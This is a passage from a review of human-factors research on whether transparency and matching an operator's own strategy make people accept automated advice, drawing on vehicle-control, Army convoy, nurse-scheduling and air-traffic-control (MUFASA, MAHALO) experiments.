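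Confidence information has helped more in other studies. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft in flight, and those who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. In the vehicle task, "somewhat confident" advice was still right more often than not, so rejecting all of it would have hurt participants' performance. Graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", have also helped people who had a second task to attend to. A confidence label may be more useful to a busy operator who can't check everything than to a student with one task and 25 seconds to do it.

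### How well the result holds up

The vehicle task grew out of experiments by Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020). According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's summary, people in both experiments used advice more accurately when they saw more of the reasoning, without being slower or having a higher workload. Some displays also showed what was uncertain in the surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, which could lead people to accept correct advice more often. Unlike a confidence label, this information directs the operator to a particular input that might be wrong.

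Later experiments have had mostly consistent results on accuracy but less consistent results on trust. Gegoff and colleagues found higher trust with more transparency, as did Tatasciore and Loft in their experiment on time pressure, but a 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft did not. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, transparency improved accuracy when advice was less reliable because participants accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice. When advice was highly reliable, transparency did not reduce misuse, and the researchers suspected that participants were not looking at the extra information closely enough to check the advice.

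The most worrying result for designers comes from Bhaskara and colleagues (2021). With more transparency, their participants followed the automation's advice more, rejected less of its wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong, as in case B of the invented example earlier. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice. This warning rests more on Bhaskara and colleagues' data, because Tatasciore and colleagues' own participants did not accept more wrong advice when transparency increased.

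People have also reported more trust without making better decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, participants reported more trust with a high amount of additional information than with a medium amount, but the information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

The two most recent experiments in the series, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), did not reproduce the gain in accuracy. Participants sometimes chose the level of transparency. When the researchers set the level, high transparency made decisions faster but no more accurate than low transparency. However, when they pooled the data from all their work to date using the vehicle task, higher transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered workload and increased trust.

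The pooled result deserves more weight than the two null results, because a single experiment can easily miss an effect as modest as a five-point increase in the hit rate by chance. But the pooled experiments share a task, so they can't show how far the effect extends beyond it. In all of these missions the operator has one recommendation at a time, a display built to expose the aid's errors, and little else to do. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that experts in the field more often supervise automation and step in when necessary than respond to isolated proposals.

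### Trust and complacency in Army experiments

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested whether each level of transparency in the SAT model increases trust. For this US Army Research Laboratory study, 45 students monitored a simulated robot vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. One group of 15 saw icons for the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. A second group also saw map zones that explained changes in those icons, such as rough terrain or an area where an enemy might be jamming signals. The third group saw all of this, plus the robot's forecast of its own condition and which zones were uncertain.

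The students filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the task. Trust rose only in the second group, from 57.2 to 60.7. It fell from 54.6 to 52.7 in the first group and from 61.5 to 60.1 in the third. The differences in change between groups were just significant (p = .045), but no comparison between pairs of groups was, and a second questionnaire, also given before and after, showed no significant difference in change (p = .68). The third group's trust also started almost seven points higher than the first's, a gap about twice as large as the largest change in any group.

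Groups of 15 are too small to support the conclusion that reasons build trust and forecasts reduce it. The figures do show that the steady rise in trust from level to level that Boyce and colleagues predicted is hard to find, even in a study designed to find it. The students only watched the robot, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have followed its advice.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined acceptance. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, and a software agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a different route. The researchers studied complacency, meaning that operators let through recommendations they should have stopped, by counting how often participants accepted a wrong one.

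In the first of two experiments, the map showed possible trouble on the convoy's current route but nothing about the alternative. Participants who saw RoboLeader's reasons were less complacent. Transparency helped by making them accept advice less often, whereas in the vehicle task it helped by making people accept more of the right advice. But when the researchers added further information that left the situation ambiguous, complacency returned, performance fell, and participants' trust matched RoboLeader's reliability less well.

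In the second experiment, the map showed possible trouble on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to complacency. A likely explanation is that participants could now judge the proposal from the map, whereas those who knew nothing about the alternative route could judge it only by the agent's reasons. The ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided more quickly. Individual differences also mattered more in this experiment. Wright and colleagues recommend caution about how much reasoning to show and what to include in it.

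In the vehicle experiments, responses were both faster and better, and the researchers counted speed as a benefit. In the convoy study, operators with ambiguous information were also faster, but apparently because they had stopped trying to resolve the ambiguity.

### What people report and what they do

Outside simulators, most of the evidence on explanations and trust consists of ratings. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of .196 between the explainability of an AI system and people's trust in it (95% confidence interval .174 to .218). This is small by the usual conventions, though they call it moderate. Differences in explainability are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two equal groups, the correlation would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations,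 half the effect on trust that Sargent and colleagues found for transparency in automation.

That interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it is a poor guide to what to expect of any one system. Atf and Lewis describe the variation between studies as pronounced. If their interval takes that variation into account, its width implies that the true correlations have a standard deviation of no more than about 0.11. At that maximum, 95% of them would lie between roughly zero and .4. If the interval ignores the variation, the range could be wider. The selection of studies is also puzzling, because Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies but list 30 that used qualitative methods.

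Individual studies since then have found a similar increase. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated an AI system's decisions from charts, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised their trust from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and raised their sense of understanding by slightly more. A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the AI more because they felt they understood it better, but the study measured understanding only through their own ratings.

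Software engineers reacted similarly to an AI that reviews code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), their trust averaged 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with limited explanations or none. Neither result shows whether people should have trusted these systems more. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's advice improves people's performance little compared with the advice alone, and that studies at higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains.

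People also don't necessarily name explanations as their main reason for trust. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (*Towards HCXAI*, 2026) asked 41 healthcare professionals what makes them trust clinical AI, and explainability ranked below clinical validation and freedom from bias. Respondents still wanted explanations, and they trusted AI more with administrative tasks than with direct clinical decisions. Most were from the Spanish region of Navarra and all had answered an e-mail invitation, so people already interested in AI may be overrepresented. They also ranked these factors without having to make a real decision about a patient.

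Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, studied a more realistic decision. They tested a prototype with 16 people at a hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants who regularly drew up shift plans. The system forecast how many nurses a ward would need and suggested changes to the plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift had too many staff. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without one.

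Participants generally spoke well of the explanations, but they did not accept significantly more suggestions with them (an average of 4.50 out of six) than without them (4.44, p = .73). Their confidence in their decisions (5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without, p = .89) and their scores on a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly either.

With only sixteen people, the study can rule out a very large effect but little else. The comparison's precision depends on how consistent each person was across the two sets, which can't be determined from the averages. If the correlation between people's two scores was about 0.5, the data are compatible with anything from 0.8 fewer accepted suggestions to 0.9 more. The upper end is 15 percentage points, around four times the rise in acceptance in the vehicle experiment. Among students who saw no confidence labels, transparency raised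 trust by about a third of a standard deviation. If explanations raised the planners' trust by as much, a study of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

The explanations also added little to the suggestions. An experienced planner given the reason "reduction of overstaffing" can already see from the staffing numbers that a shift has too many nurses. Similarly, in the second convoy experiment, the agent's reasons had little effect on people who could already see the situation. Planners who felt more confident in their decisions accepted fewer suggestions, which suggests that they were relying on their own knowledge of the ward.

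The prototype's other form of transparency, a shaded band showing the uncertainty of the forecasts, had a clearer but unwelcome effect. With the band, the planners' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Many misread the band. They almost always identified the days that needed action, but did badly when Rollwagen and colleagues asked on which days the forecast was most or least certain. Students who had learned that "somewhat confident" meant 60% could at least act on the label. Lower confidence might be a good thing if the forecasts are uncertain, but these planners became less confident without being able to tell which forecasts to doubt.

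Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked. With explanations, the share of their gaze on the suggestions rose from about 19% to 24%, and the share on the shift plan fell from 73% to 65%. Some of this change is expected, because the explanations added text beside the suggestions. Rollwagen and colleagues think that the explanations also reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That would save time when a suggestion is sound, but a planner who doesn't check the plan could miss that the system had taken the wrong nurse off a shift.

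## Do operators accept advice more readily when it matches their own way of working?

Designers can explain an aid's advice to help operators make sense of it, and can also change the advice to match what the operator would have done without the aid. Strategic conformance is how closely a system's way of solving a problem matches the individual operator's. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, argues that air traffic controllers reject decision aids partly because the software solves problems differently from them, and that they would be more willing to accept its advice if its approach were closer to theirs.

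Controllers can differ in this way because most conflicts have several safe solutions. If two aircraft converge at right angles, a controller can turn either one behind the other, turn one ahead of the other, or turn both a little. Many controllers prefer to turn one behind the other, because a single instruction settles the conflict and they hardly need to monitor it afterwards. Others turn both, which shares the detour more fairly. Software that minimizes distance or fuel may choose a different solution, and there is no agreed standard for which is best.

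### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Designers had already tried to build controllers' rules of thumb into software, but they could never be sure it would choose what a given controller would. The MUFASA project, part of the European air traffic modernization programme SESAR, avoided this problem by recording what controllers did and playing it back to them as a machine's advice, without using any conflict-solving software.

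Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, took part. In the first week, each solved conflicts by hand in 16 two-minute scenarios. The researchers had built these from four traffic situations, which they rotated and relabelled so that nobody would recognize them. The researchers spent the next two weeks turning recordings of the first week into advice. The controllers then faced the same conflicts again with what they believed was an automated aid.

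Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had chosen a different aircraft, a different type of instruction or a different direction. The researchers told the controllers, truthfully, that the advice would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. If they did nothing, the advice lapsed in one version of the task and took effect automatically in the other. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognized their own solutions.

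| | Matching advice | Non-matching advice | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Agreement (standard deviations from average) | +0.23 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Response time (seconds) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

Controllers accepted advice more often when it matched their own way of working (p = .005). They also agreed with it more (p = .001) and responded to it faster (p = .007). But heavy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as matching did. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice.

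The experiment gave controllers only safe advice, so it measured something like a hit rate but no false alarm rate. It can't show whether controllers would also accept more wrong advice if it resembled their own solutions.

The advice may also have differed in quality. Westin acknowledges that the layout of each conflict favoured certain solutions, and in one conflict 94% of the recorded solutions sent the same aircraft ahead of the other. When a controller had made a popular choice, the researchers had to use a less popular one as the colleague's different solution. Controllers may have rejected some of these solutions because they were worse, rather than because they were someone else's.

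### Why did controllers reject their own solutions?

The most surprising result was how often controllers rejected advice that repeated what they had done themselves. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project page, gives the figure as 61 of 256 replays, or 23.8%. Westin gives 64, or 25%, which fits the other totals in the thesis. (Sixteen controllers with 16 runs each would have seen only 128 replays, so each probably went through the set twice, once in each version of the task.)

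A mismatch in strategy explains less than half of controllers' resistance to their colleagues' solutions. Controllers rejected 43% of those solutions, but they also rejected about 25% of their own, so the mismatch accounts for about 18 percentage points.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) looked into three possible causes: controllers might be inconsistent, they might be biased against machines, or they might not have understood the advice from the display. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees.

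Each of the 14 controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand, with other scenarios in between to disguise the repetition. Westin later classified the solutions in several ways and counted a controller as consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched.

| What counts as the same solution | Consistent controllers (of 14) |
|---|---|
| The aircraft that the controller instructs first passes behind the other, or ahead of it | 11 |
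| The same aircraft ends up ahead | 8 |
| The controller instructs one aircraft, or both | 8 |
| The same aircraft gets the same type of instruction in the same direction | 1 |

Suppose a controller turns aircraft A left to pass behind aircraft B on one occasion. On another, the controller turns B right and then A right, so that B passes behind A. These count as the same solution under the first classification, because the first aircraft instructed passes behind the other both times, but as different solutions under the second and third.

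In MUFASA, matching advice had to agree with the controller's earlier solution on the aircraft, the type of instruction and the direction. That is close to the strictest classification, under which hardly anyone was consistent. Westin also reanalysed the solutions the Shannon controllers had recorded by hand, and in one of the four conflicts only one of the 16 controllers was consistent at that level of detail. The replayed "own" solution may therefore have been just one of several that a controller used, and some controllers may have found a better one while practising.

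This makes inconsistency the most plausible of the three causes. But Westin and colleagues did not check whether the least consistent controllers rejected matching advice most often, which would have been a more direct test.

A designer could not rely on asking controllers how they work, because their answers differed from what they did in the simulator. In a questionnaire, four of the 14 said they would send aircraft B behind A, and none said they would send A behind B. In the simulator, however, seven consistently put A behind B, and only one consistently did the reverse.

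In a test for bias against machines, five experienced controllers each received four pieces of advice, two supposedly from another controller and two from automation. One of each pair matched the controller's own style. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, and the one they rejected was labelled as automation and matched the controller's style. Acceptance was too close to the maximum for the experiment to show an effect of either the label or the match.

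Although both sources gave identical solutions, the controllers afterwards rated the supposedly human advice as safer (a 6.6% lean towards the human source) and closer to how they would have solved the conflict themselves (19%). However, two of the five controllers gave neutral answers to every question, so the preference came from only three people. A standard trust questionnaire also showed no notable difference between the sources.

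Two of the five also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One participant said there was no reason to distrust the suggestions. In this group, acceptance may have reflected a general willingness to follow safe advice more than a judgment of each solution.

A bias against machines might also take longer to appear. In the earlier research that Westin reviews, people often at first expected more of automation than of human advisers, but forgave its errors less easily. The aid in this experiment never made an error, so the experiment didn't test how controllers would react to one.

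In the first experiment, controllers who selected an aircraft saw a ring around it, with coloured bands marking the headings that would lead to a conflict at its current speed. A controller could misread this display and reject a familiar solution without recognising it. The nine trainees in the follow-up therefore used both this ring and a richer display that showed the unsafe combinations of heading and speed as triangles. The shape of each triangle helped them work out where the other aircraft was and how to avoid it.

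The trainees found the richer display more cluttered, but easier to understand and better at showing why the aid had suggested a solution. However, they accepted no more advice with it, taking 13 of 18 suggestions with each display. This is only weak evidence about explanations, because the triangles showed the limits on an aircraft's movement and not why the aid preferred one solution to another.

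Trainees accepted 77.8% of matching advice and 66.7% of non-matching advice, a difference of two pieces of advice that was not significant. In the 2015 paper, Westin and colleagues call this a much smaller effect than in the first experiment. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, describe acceptance in the same study as similar in degree to earlier results. With 18 pieces of advice of each kind, the data fit the original gain of 18 percentage points about as well as they fit no gain at all. (The MAHALO simulations, with the 34 Italian and Swedish controllers described earlier, later gave these ideas a larger test.)

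Changing the display may also have changed what counted as a match. The researchers had worked out each trainee's style from solutions made with the simpler ring. With the triangles, which showed the effect of changing speed, trainees tended to use speed instructions more often (p = .072). They also tended to agree more with non-matching than matching advice when using the triangles, but this difference was not significant. Designers may therefore need to refit an aid to an operator's habits whenever they change the display.

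### Losing control over the decision

Controllers may object to automation for reasons other than a mismatch with their way of working. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, interviewed 20 controllers at a European air navigation service. When asked which parts of the job were most motivating, 38.5% of the answers were about radar work, including finding and solving conflicts. The most common complaint was having no traffic. Controllers wanted automation to take over boring, standardized tasks so that they could concentrate on conflicts. An aid that solves conflicts takes over some of the work they most enjoy, even if it solves them the way the controllers would.

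All 20 controllers also said that automation could not perform the core tasks better than people. Bekier and colleagues caution that the question was leading and that the controllers all worked for one provider.

Bekier's doctoral thesis, *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, found that trust and job satisfaction explained only 4–7% of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept automation. Willingness dropped at a "tipping point", where the automation took decisions away from the controller. People who were not controllers had the same tipping point in a later experiment, so professional pride can't be the whole explanation. In Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), the researcher Rieth similarly says that people are more likely to feel a loss of autonomy and competence when automation moves from providing information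 to making decisions.

These findings concern willingness to work with a whole system, which may differ from accepting one piece of advice. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) cites earlier evidence that acceptance falls as automation gains authority over decisions. Yet the Shannon controllers responded no differently whether unanswered advice would take effect automatically or lapse. They nearly always answered before the time ran out, so in practice they kept control of the decision in both versions.

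Advice that matches a controller's own way of working might make losing control easier to accept, because the aircraft would still move as the controller wanted. But it might also make the work duller, since the controller would spend more time approving familiar solutions and less time devising them. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger.

### What matching can cost

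Matching advice to controllers' own way of working works best for introducing a new aid. Controllers may need to use an aid before they trust it, but may be unwilling to try it without that trust. Advice that resembles their own decisions could encourage them to start using the aid, and they could save some time by approving a solution instead of working it out.

Westin and colleagues acknowledge that an aid that copies its operator can also copy the operator's errors. Suppose a controller overlooks a third aircraft in one conflict out of 50. If an aid made the same kind of error equally often but independently, both would miss the aircraft in only one conflict out of 2,500. An aid that had learned the error from the controller could miss the aircraft every time the controller did. The controller would also struggle to catch the aid's error, because the advice would look sensible.

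Matching can also mean giving up better solutions. If an aid finds a shorter route that is just as safe but proposes the operator's usual one, the operator gains nothing from its calculations. Westin expects matching to bring faster responses, a lower workload and greater use of the system, but not individual solutions that are better than the operator's.

One way to limit both drawbacks is to match the operator's reasoning instead of the final solution. If a controller cares most about minimizing later monitoring, an aid could give that goal the same weight while checking every aircraft more consistently than a person can. But the researchers tested advice that matched controllers' solutions, and they can't reliably infer a controller's reasons from a solution. Two controllers may turn the same aircraft right for different reasons, and neither may be able to say exactly why.

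Aids fitted to each controller's habits may also make handovers harder. Controllers often work in pairs, and one must be able to take over the traffic from another. The person taking over may find it harder to understand what a colleague's aid has been doing and predict what it will suggest next. Training often aims to make working styles more alike for this reason. Westin suggests that in some workplaces, such as the flight deck, it may be better to limit individual differences than to design for them.

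Matching also raises an ethical concern. Westin warns that it can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. If designers use matching to win operators over, they could encourage the same misuse they hope to prevent with explanations.

Westin and colleagues propose using matching temporarily. A new aid would begin with advice close to the operator's own solutions, then gradually suggest more solutions the operator would not have chosen as trust and use grew. It could eventually teach operators better methods while they continued to accept its advice.

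This plan is weakest when the advice changes from familiar to unfamiliar. While the advice matches their own way of working, operators learn that the aid agrees with them, but they learn little about whether to trust it when it disagrees. Their trust might disappear at the first unfamiliar suggestion, or it might last and lead them to accept an unfamiliar suggestion that is wrong.

Trust may not grow with use. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, people became less accepting of higher levels of automation after working on a task with automation. That experiment did not test matching advice, but it contradicts the assumption that familiarity will prepare operators for a more independent aid. To test the proposal, researchers could first give one group of controllers matching advice and another group ordinary advice. They would then give both groups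 the same unfamiliar advice, some of it wrong, and compare how much of the right and the wrong advice each group accepted.

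## Why did air traffic controllers not accept advice more readily when its reasons were shown?

The MAHALO project, which SESAR also funded, tested matching and explanation in the same simulations. The aim was to find out whether a decision aid should solve conflicts the way the controller would, make its own solutions easy to understand, or do both. Bonelli, Borst and colleagues (2022) set out the combinations in a grid in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*. They called an aid "perfect AI" if it solves the conflict as the controller would and shows why, but only "peculiar AI" if it explains a solution that seems strange.

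Explanations made no significant difference overall. Westin and colleagues had expected them to matter most for unfamiliar advice, since a controller who would have made the same turn has little need for the reasons, but some controllers seem to have responded worse to unfamiliar advice once they could see its goal.

### Three kinds of advice on three displays

The 34 controllers first solved 36 short conflicts each without an aid, in six situations repeated six times. In every conflict, two aircraft at the same altitude were on course to collide. Over the next four to six weeks, the researchers turned recordings of these sessions into advice. The controllers then returned and faced two of the six situations again, one with flight paths crossing at 68 degrees (conflict A) and one at 134 degrees (conflict B). A software agent now did the routine work, such as handing over flights and clearing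 climbs and descents. When it detected the conflict, it advised the controller to turn one of the two aircraft.

The advice came in three kinds:

- Personal advice followed the individual controller's habits. The researchers had meant to train a neural network on each controller's solutions, but there were too few for it to learn reliably. They worked out the advice themselves instead, from patterns in the six solutions that the controller had given to each conflict.
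- Group advice followed the habits of the controllers as a whole. Here there was enough data to train a network, with 720 solutions for the Italian simulation and 1,296 for the Swedish one, which reused the Italian data. The network took in an image of the conflict and chose among 16 bands of heading change, such as a right turn of 11 to 15 degrees.
- Optimized advice ignored the controllers' habits. A program learned by trial and error to tune an existing conflict-solving algorithm, which treats other aircraft like charges that repel and the destination like one that attracts. Its goal was to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

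The plainest display showed only a line for the advised heading. The medium one added a diagram with red zones for the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The fullest also had a short text about the solution, including its target separation distance, which is how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display once in each of the two conflicts, making 18 runs.

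Two controllers' data contained errors, which left 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Westin and colleagues analysed the two countries separately because the optimized advice and the response buttons differed between them. They used the seven measures described earlier. According to Bonelli and colleagues' plan, controllers answered questions about trust only in a questionnaire at the end of the session. By then each controller had used all three displays, so the answers can't show whether any display raised trust.

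### What changed the controllers' responses

More transparency had no significant effect of its own on any measure, and the trend was towards less acceptance and agreement.

The null result for acceptance is weaker than it sounds because the researchers' test treats the nine combinations as nine separate conditions. It can show that responses differed somewhere among the nine, which they did in three of the four cases, but it can't isolate the effect of the display. The researchers did isolate that effect in their analysis of agreement ratings, and found none. Even so, a comparison of two displays among 18 people would usually detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations but could easily miss one half that size.

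The kind of advice did matter, though in no consistent direction:

| | Separation the optimized advice aimed for (nautical miles) | Advice with the highest agreement | Advice with the lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 | Optimized | Personal and group |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 | Varied with the display | Varied with the display |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 | Personal and optimized | Group |
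| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 | Personal and group | Optimized |

Part of the reason is that the "optimized" advice differed between the two countries. In Italy, it came about 20 seconds into the run and proposed a turn of around 15 degrees, with a tighter separation than most controllers' personal advice. In Sweden, it came after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for a wider separation than most personal advice, about twice the usual minimum of five nautical miles for this kind of airspace. In conflict B, the Swedish controllers often changed the advice, tending to bring the aircraft closer together.

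A more basic problem was that the personal advice, which was supposed to copy the controllers, did not always seem the closest to their own solutions. In Italian conflict A, controllers with the plainest display rated the optimized advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice (p = .005). They also changed the separation in the optimized advice by only 0.54 nautical miles on average, against 1.62 for the personal advice. Westin and colleagues call the personal models the least stable of the three. A few controllers had solved a conflict much the same way all six times, but most had varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn or the distance, as had the controllers in the 2015 display test. In MUFASA, the matching advice at least repeated a solution the controller had once used.

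Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues later wrote in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (2023) that the greatest benefits came from highly matched automation with low transparency. The Swedish results give some support to the claim about matching. Italian conflict A contradicts it, unless the optimized advice counts as the better match, which is how the controllers rated it.

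### How an explanation can lower acceptance

Separation distance was the clearest sign of what a controller preferred. During the first session, some controllers regularly left more room between aircraft than others. Westin and colleagues therefore split the controllers in half for each conflict, based on how close their usual separation was to the optimized advice, and compared how the two halves responded to that advice.

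The near and far controllers differed most clearly in Italian conflict B with the fullest display, where the near controllers accepted the advice more readily (p = .014). The median near controller left the separation distance exactly as advised, while the median far controller changed it by 2.57 nautical miles (p < .001). With the same display in Swedish conflict B, the median change was 1.05 nautical miles for the near controllers and 3.24 for the far ones (p = .038).

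According to Westin and colleagues, the explanation showed some controllers that the advice differed from what they would normally do. A controller who sees only a heading line has to estimate how far apart the aircraft will pass, while the text gives the distance. Someone who normally leaves eight nautical miles reads "7.7" and accepts the advice, but someone who normally leaves five and a half reads the same figure and makes the turn smaller. Both understand the advice, but the second controller can also see how much to change it to match their usual spacing.

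The explanation also gave that controller no reason to accept the advice. Its text included the distance the advice aimed for, but not why that distance was better than the controller's usual one. Westin and colleagues suggest that future systems should explain why their solution is better than the one the operator prefers. MAHALO didn't test that kind of explanation, which might have had a different effect.

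This can leave average acceptance unchanged. Suppose that equal numbers of near and far controllers each accept 70% of the advice without an explanation, but that with one, near controllers accept 90% and far controllers 50%. The average is still 70%.

| | Near controllers | Far controllers | Average if half are far | Average if 70% are far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
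| With explanation | 90% | 50% | 70% | 62% |

If the groups are equal in size, a study that reports only the average will find that explanations have no effect, even though every controller responded to them. With the same display, average acceptance falls by eight percentage points if 70% of the controllers are far and rises by eight if 70% are near. The result depends on how many controllers happen to like the advice, which designers can change by aiming for a different separation. The Italian and Swedish versions of the optimized advice differed by three to four nautical miles, so the same explanation could have pleased one set of controllers and put off the other.

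The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive but weak. If the researchers compared the two halves on all seven measures, in four conflicts and with three displays, they made 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance. They report 11 significant differences, and the near controllers responded more favourably in ten of them. Chance would not easily produce that, but the comparisons are not independent, because they use related ratings from the same few people.

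Only six of the 11 were with the fullest display. Another four were with the heading line alone, which gave no explanation. In Italian conflict B, the near controllers already tended to accept more with the two simpler displays. It is not surprising that near controllers like the advice better, since it is closer to what they would have done. If the mechanism is right, the gap between the groups should widen as the display shows more, but Westin and colleagues did not test that directly. They compared the groups separately for each display, and a gap that is significant with one display and not with another may be the same size in both.

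The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Italian conflict A. Far controllers agreed with the advice more than near controllers did when shown only the heading line (p = .031), but less when shown the full explanation, although the second difference was not significant (p = .094). Westin and colleagues mention Swedish conflict B as an exception to the general pattern among far controllers.

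One result seems to count against the idea that explanations help when advice is close to a controller's preference. In Italian conflict B, agreement with the group advice rose as the display showed more, but agreement with the personal advice fell, when it should have gained the most. The personal advice probably didn't match each controller's preferences well. According to Westin and colleagues, the group advice better reflected the average controller. But if the personal advice was a poor match, the idea is hard to test with MAHALO's data, because the models that should have been closest to each controller were the least reliable.

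A cleaner experiment would measure each controller's usual separation over many conflicts, then give advice that differed from it by zero, one, two or three nautical miles, with and without the figure on the screen. If the mechanism is right, showing the figure should raise acceptance at zero and lower it at three.

### Did the explanations improve understanding?

Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should aim to improve operators' understanding so that they can judge whether the advice suits the situation, and that better understanding won't necessarily make them agree with it. This is sensible, but the ratings in their study don't show that transparency improved understanding.

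In Italy, controllers' ratings of whether they understood the advice did not differ significantly among the nine combinations. In Sweden they did, but the differences seem to follow the kind of advice. Controllers there found group advice harder to understand in conflict A and optimized advice harder in conflict B. The full explanation did not appear to help with the optimized advice in conflict B, where the middle half of the ratings ran from 3.8 to 6 out of 6 with the heading line and from 3 to 5.3 with the full explanation.

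The middle half of the Swedish controllers rated their understanding of personal advice at 5 or 6 with the heading line alone, so there was little room for explanations to improve it. An experienced controller needs little help to see why turning one of two converging aircraft would keep them apart. The simulations therefore fit two accounts equally well. Either controllers understood the advice better and still didn't accept more of it, or the explanations told them little about the reasons that they didn't already know.

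The ratings may not measure understanding very well either. In Italian conflict A with the fullest display, near controllers said they understood the optimized advice better than far controllers did (p = .031), although both groups were shown the same text about the same turn. Far controllers more likely gave a low score to "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" because they thought the suggestion was odd. Factual questions about the advice would have avoided this problem. MAHALO recorded eye movements in the Swedish simulation, according to its *SIM2B data collection completed*. These could show whether controllers read the text, but none of the seven measures that Westin and colleagues analysed uses them.

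Other work suggests that explanations of air traffic software can improve understanding. In the TU Delft thesis *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning found that more transparency improved ten participants' perceived and actual understanding of an agent's decisions. The situations were static, though, so no traffic was moving towards a conflict while they read. In another Delft thesis, Vaiopoulos (2023) found that visual explanations let controllers follow an automated system's plans and reasoning. Their ratings of the interface correlated with their general attitudes to new technology, so people's opinions of an explanation may partly reflect their existing views of automation.

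Understanding an agent's reasons can lead controllers to disagree with it. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud as they watched two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, control a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that each agent was taking into account. Controllers saw that Hawk was treating a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk, and they thought this was far too cautious. "The catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing", one said. The display explained Hawk's behaviour as intended, and this gave them a specific reason to doubt the agent. Without the display, they might have noticed that Hawk made unnecessary moves but not known why.

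MAHALO's summary for the European Commission, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* (CORDIS), also points out that transparency should lower acceptance when the advice is poor.

MAHALO's optimized advice wasn't objectively poor, since it aimed to keep the aircraft more than six nautical miles apart. Participants in the uninhabited vehicle task could reject advice because it was wrong, but controllers in the conflict simulations could only reject it because it differed from what they wanted, so hit rates and correct rejection rates have no clear meaning there. The median far controller in Swedish conflict B took 3.24 nautical miles off a planned separation of 10.5, which still left more than seven. That was neither misuse nor disuse, and it may have been an improvement because it shortened the detour.

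### Other reasons for the result

Without a reject button, the Italian controllers couldn't leave the advised aircraft alone and move the other one, so a controller who thought the aid had picked the wrong aircraft had to respond in a way the researchers would count as some degree of cooperation. Bonelli and colleagues noted after the first simulation that outright rejection had been rare, but if Westin and colleagues' later description is accurate, controllers in that simulation had no way to reject advice outright.

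The advice also turned only one aircraft, while some controllers prefer to turn both a little. CORDIS acknowledges this, and adds that any advice gives the controller a starting point that affects the decision. Advice also creates work, because the controller still has to find a solution but must now read the advice and compare the two. Extra explanation makes this comparison longer, and may not make it easier when the conflict involves only two aircraft.

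The simulations used only two conflicts. Each controller solved each conflict six times by hand, then saw it nine more times in the main session. By the main session, the controllers presumably had firm views about how to solve both conflicts, which would have made them hard to persuade of a different solution. This may also make them unrepresentative of controllers at work, who rarely see the same conflict 15 times.

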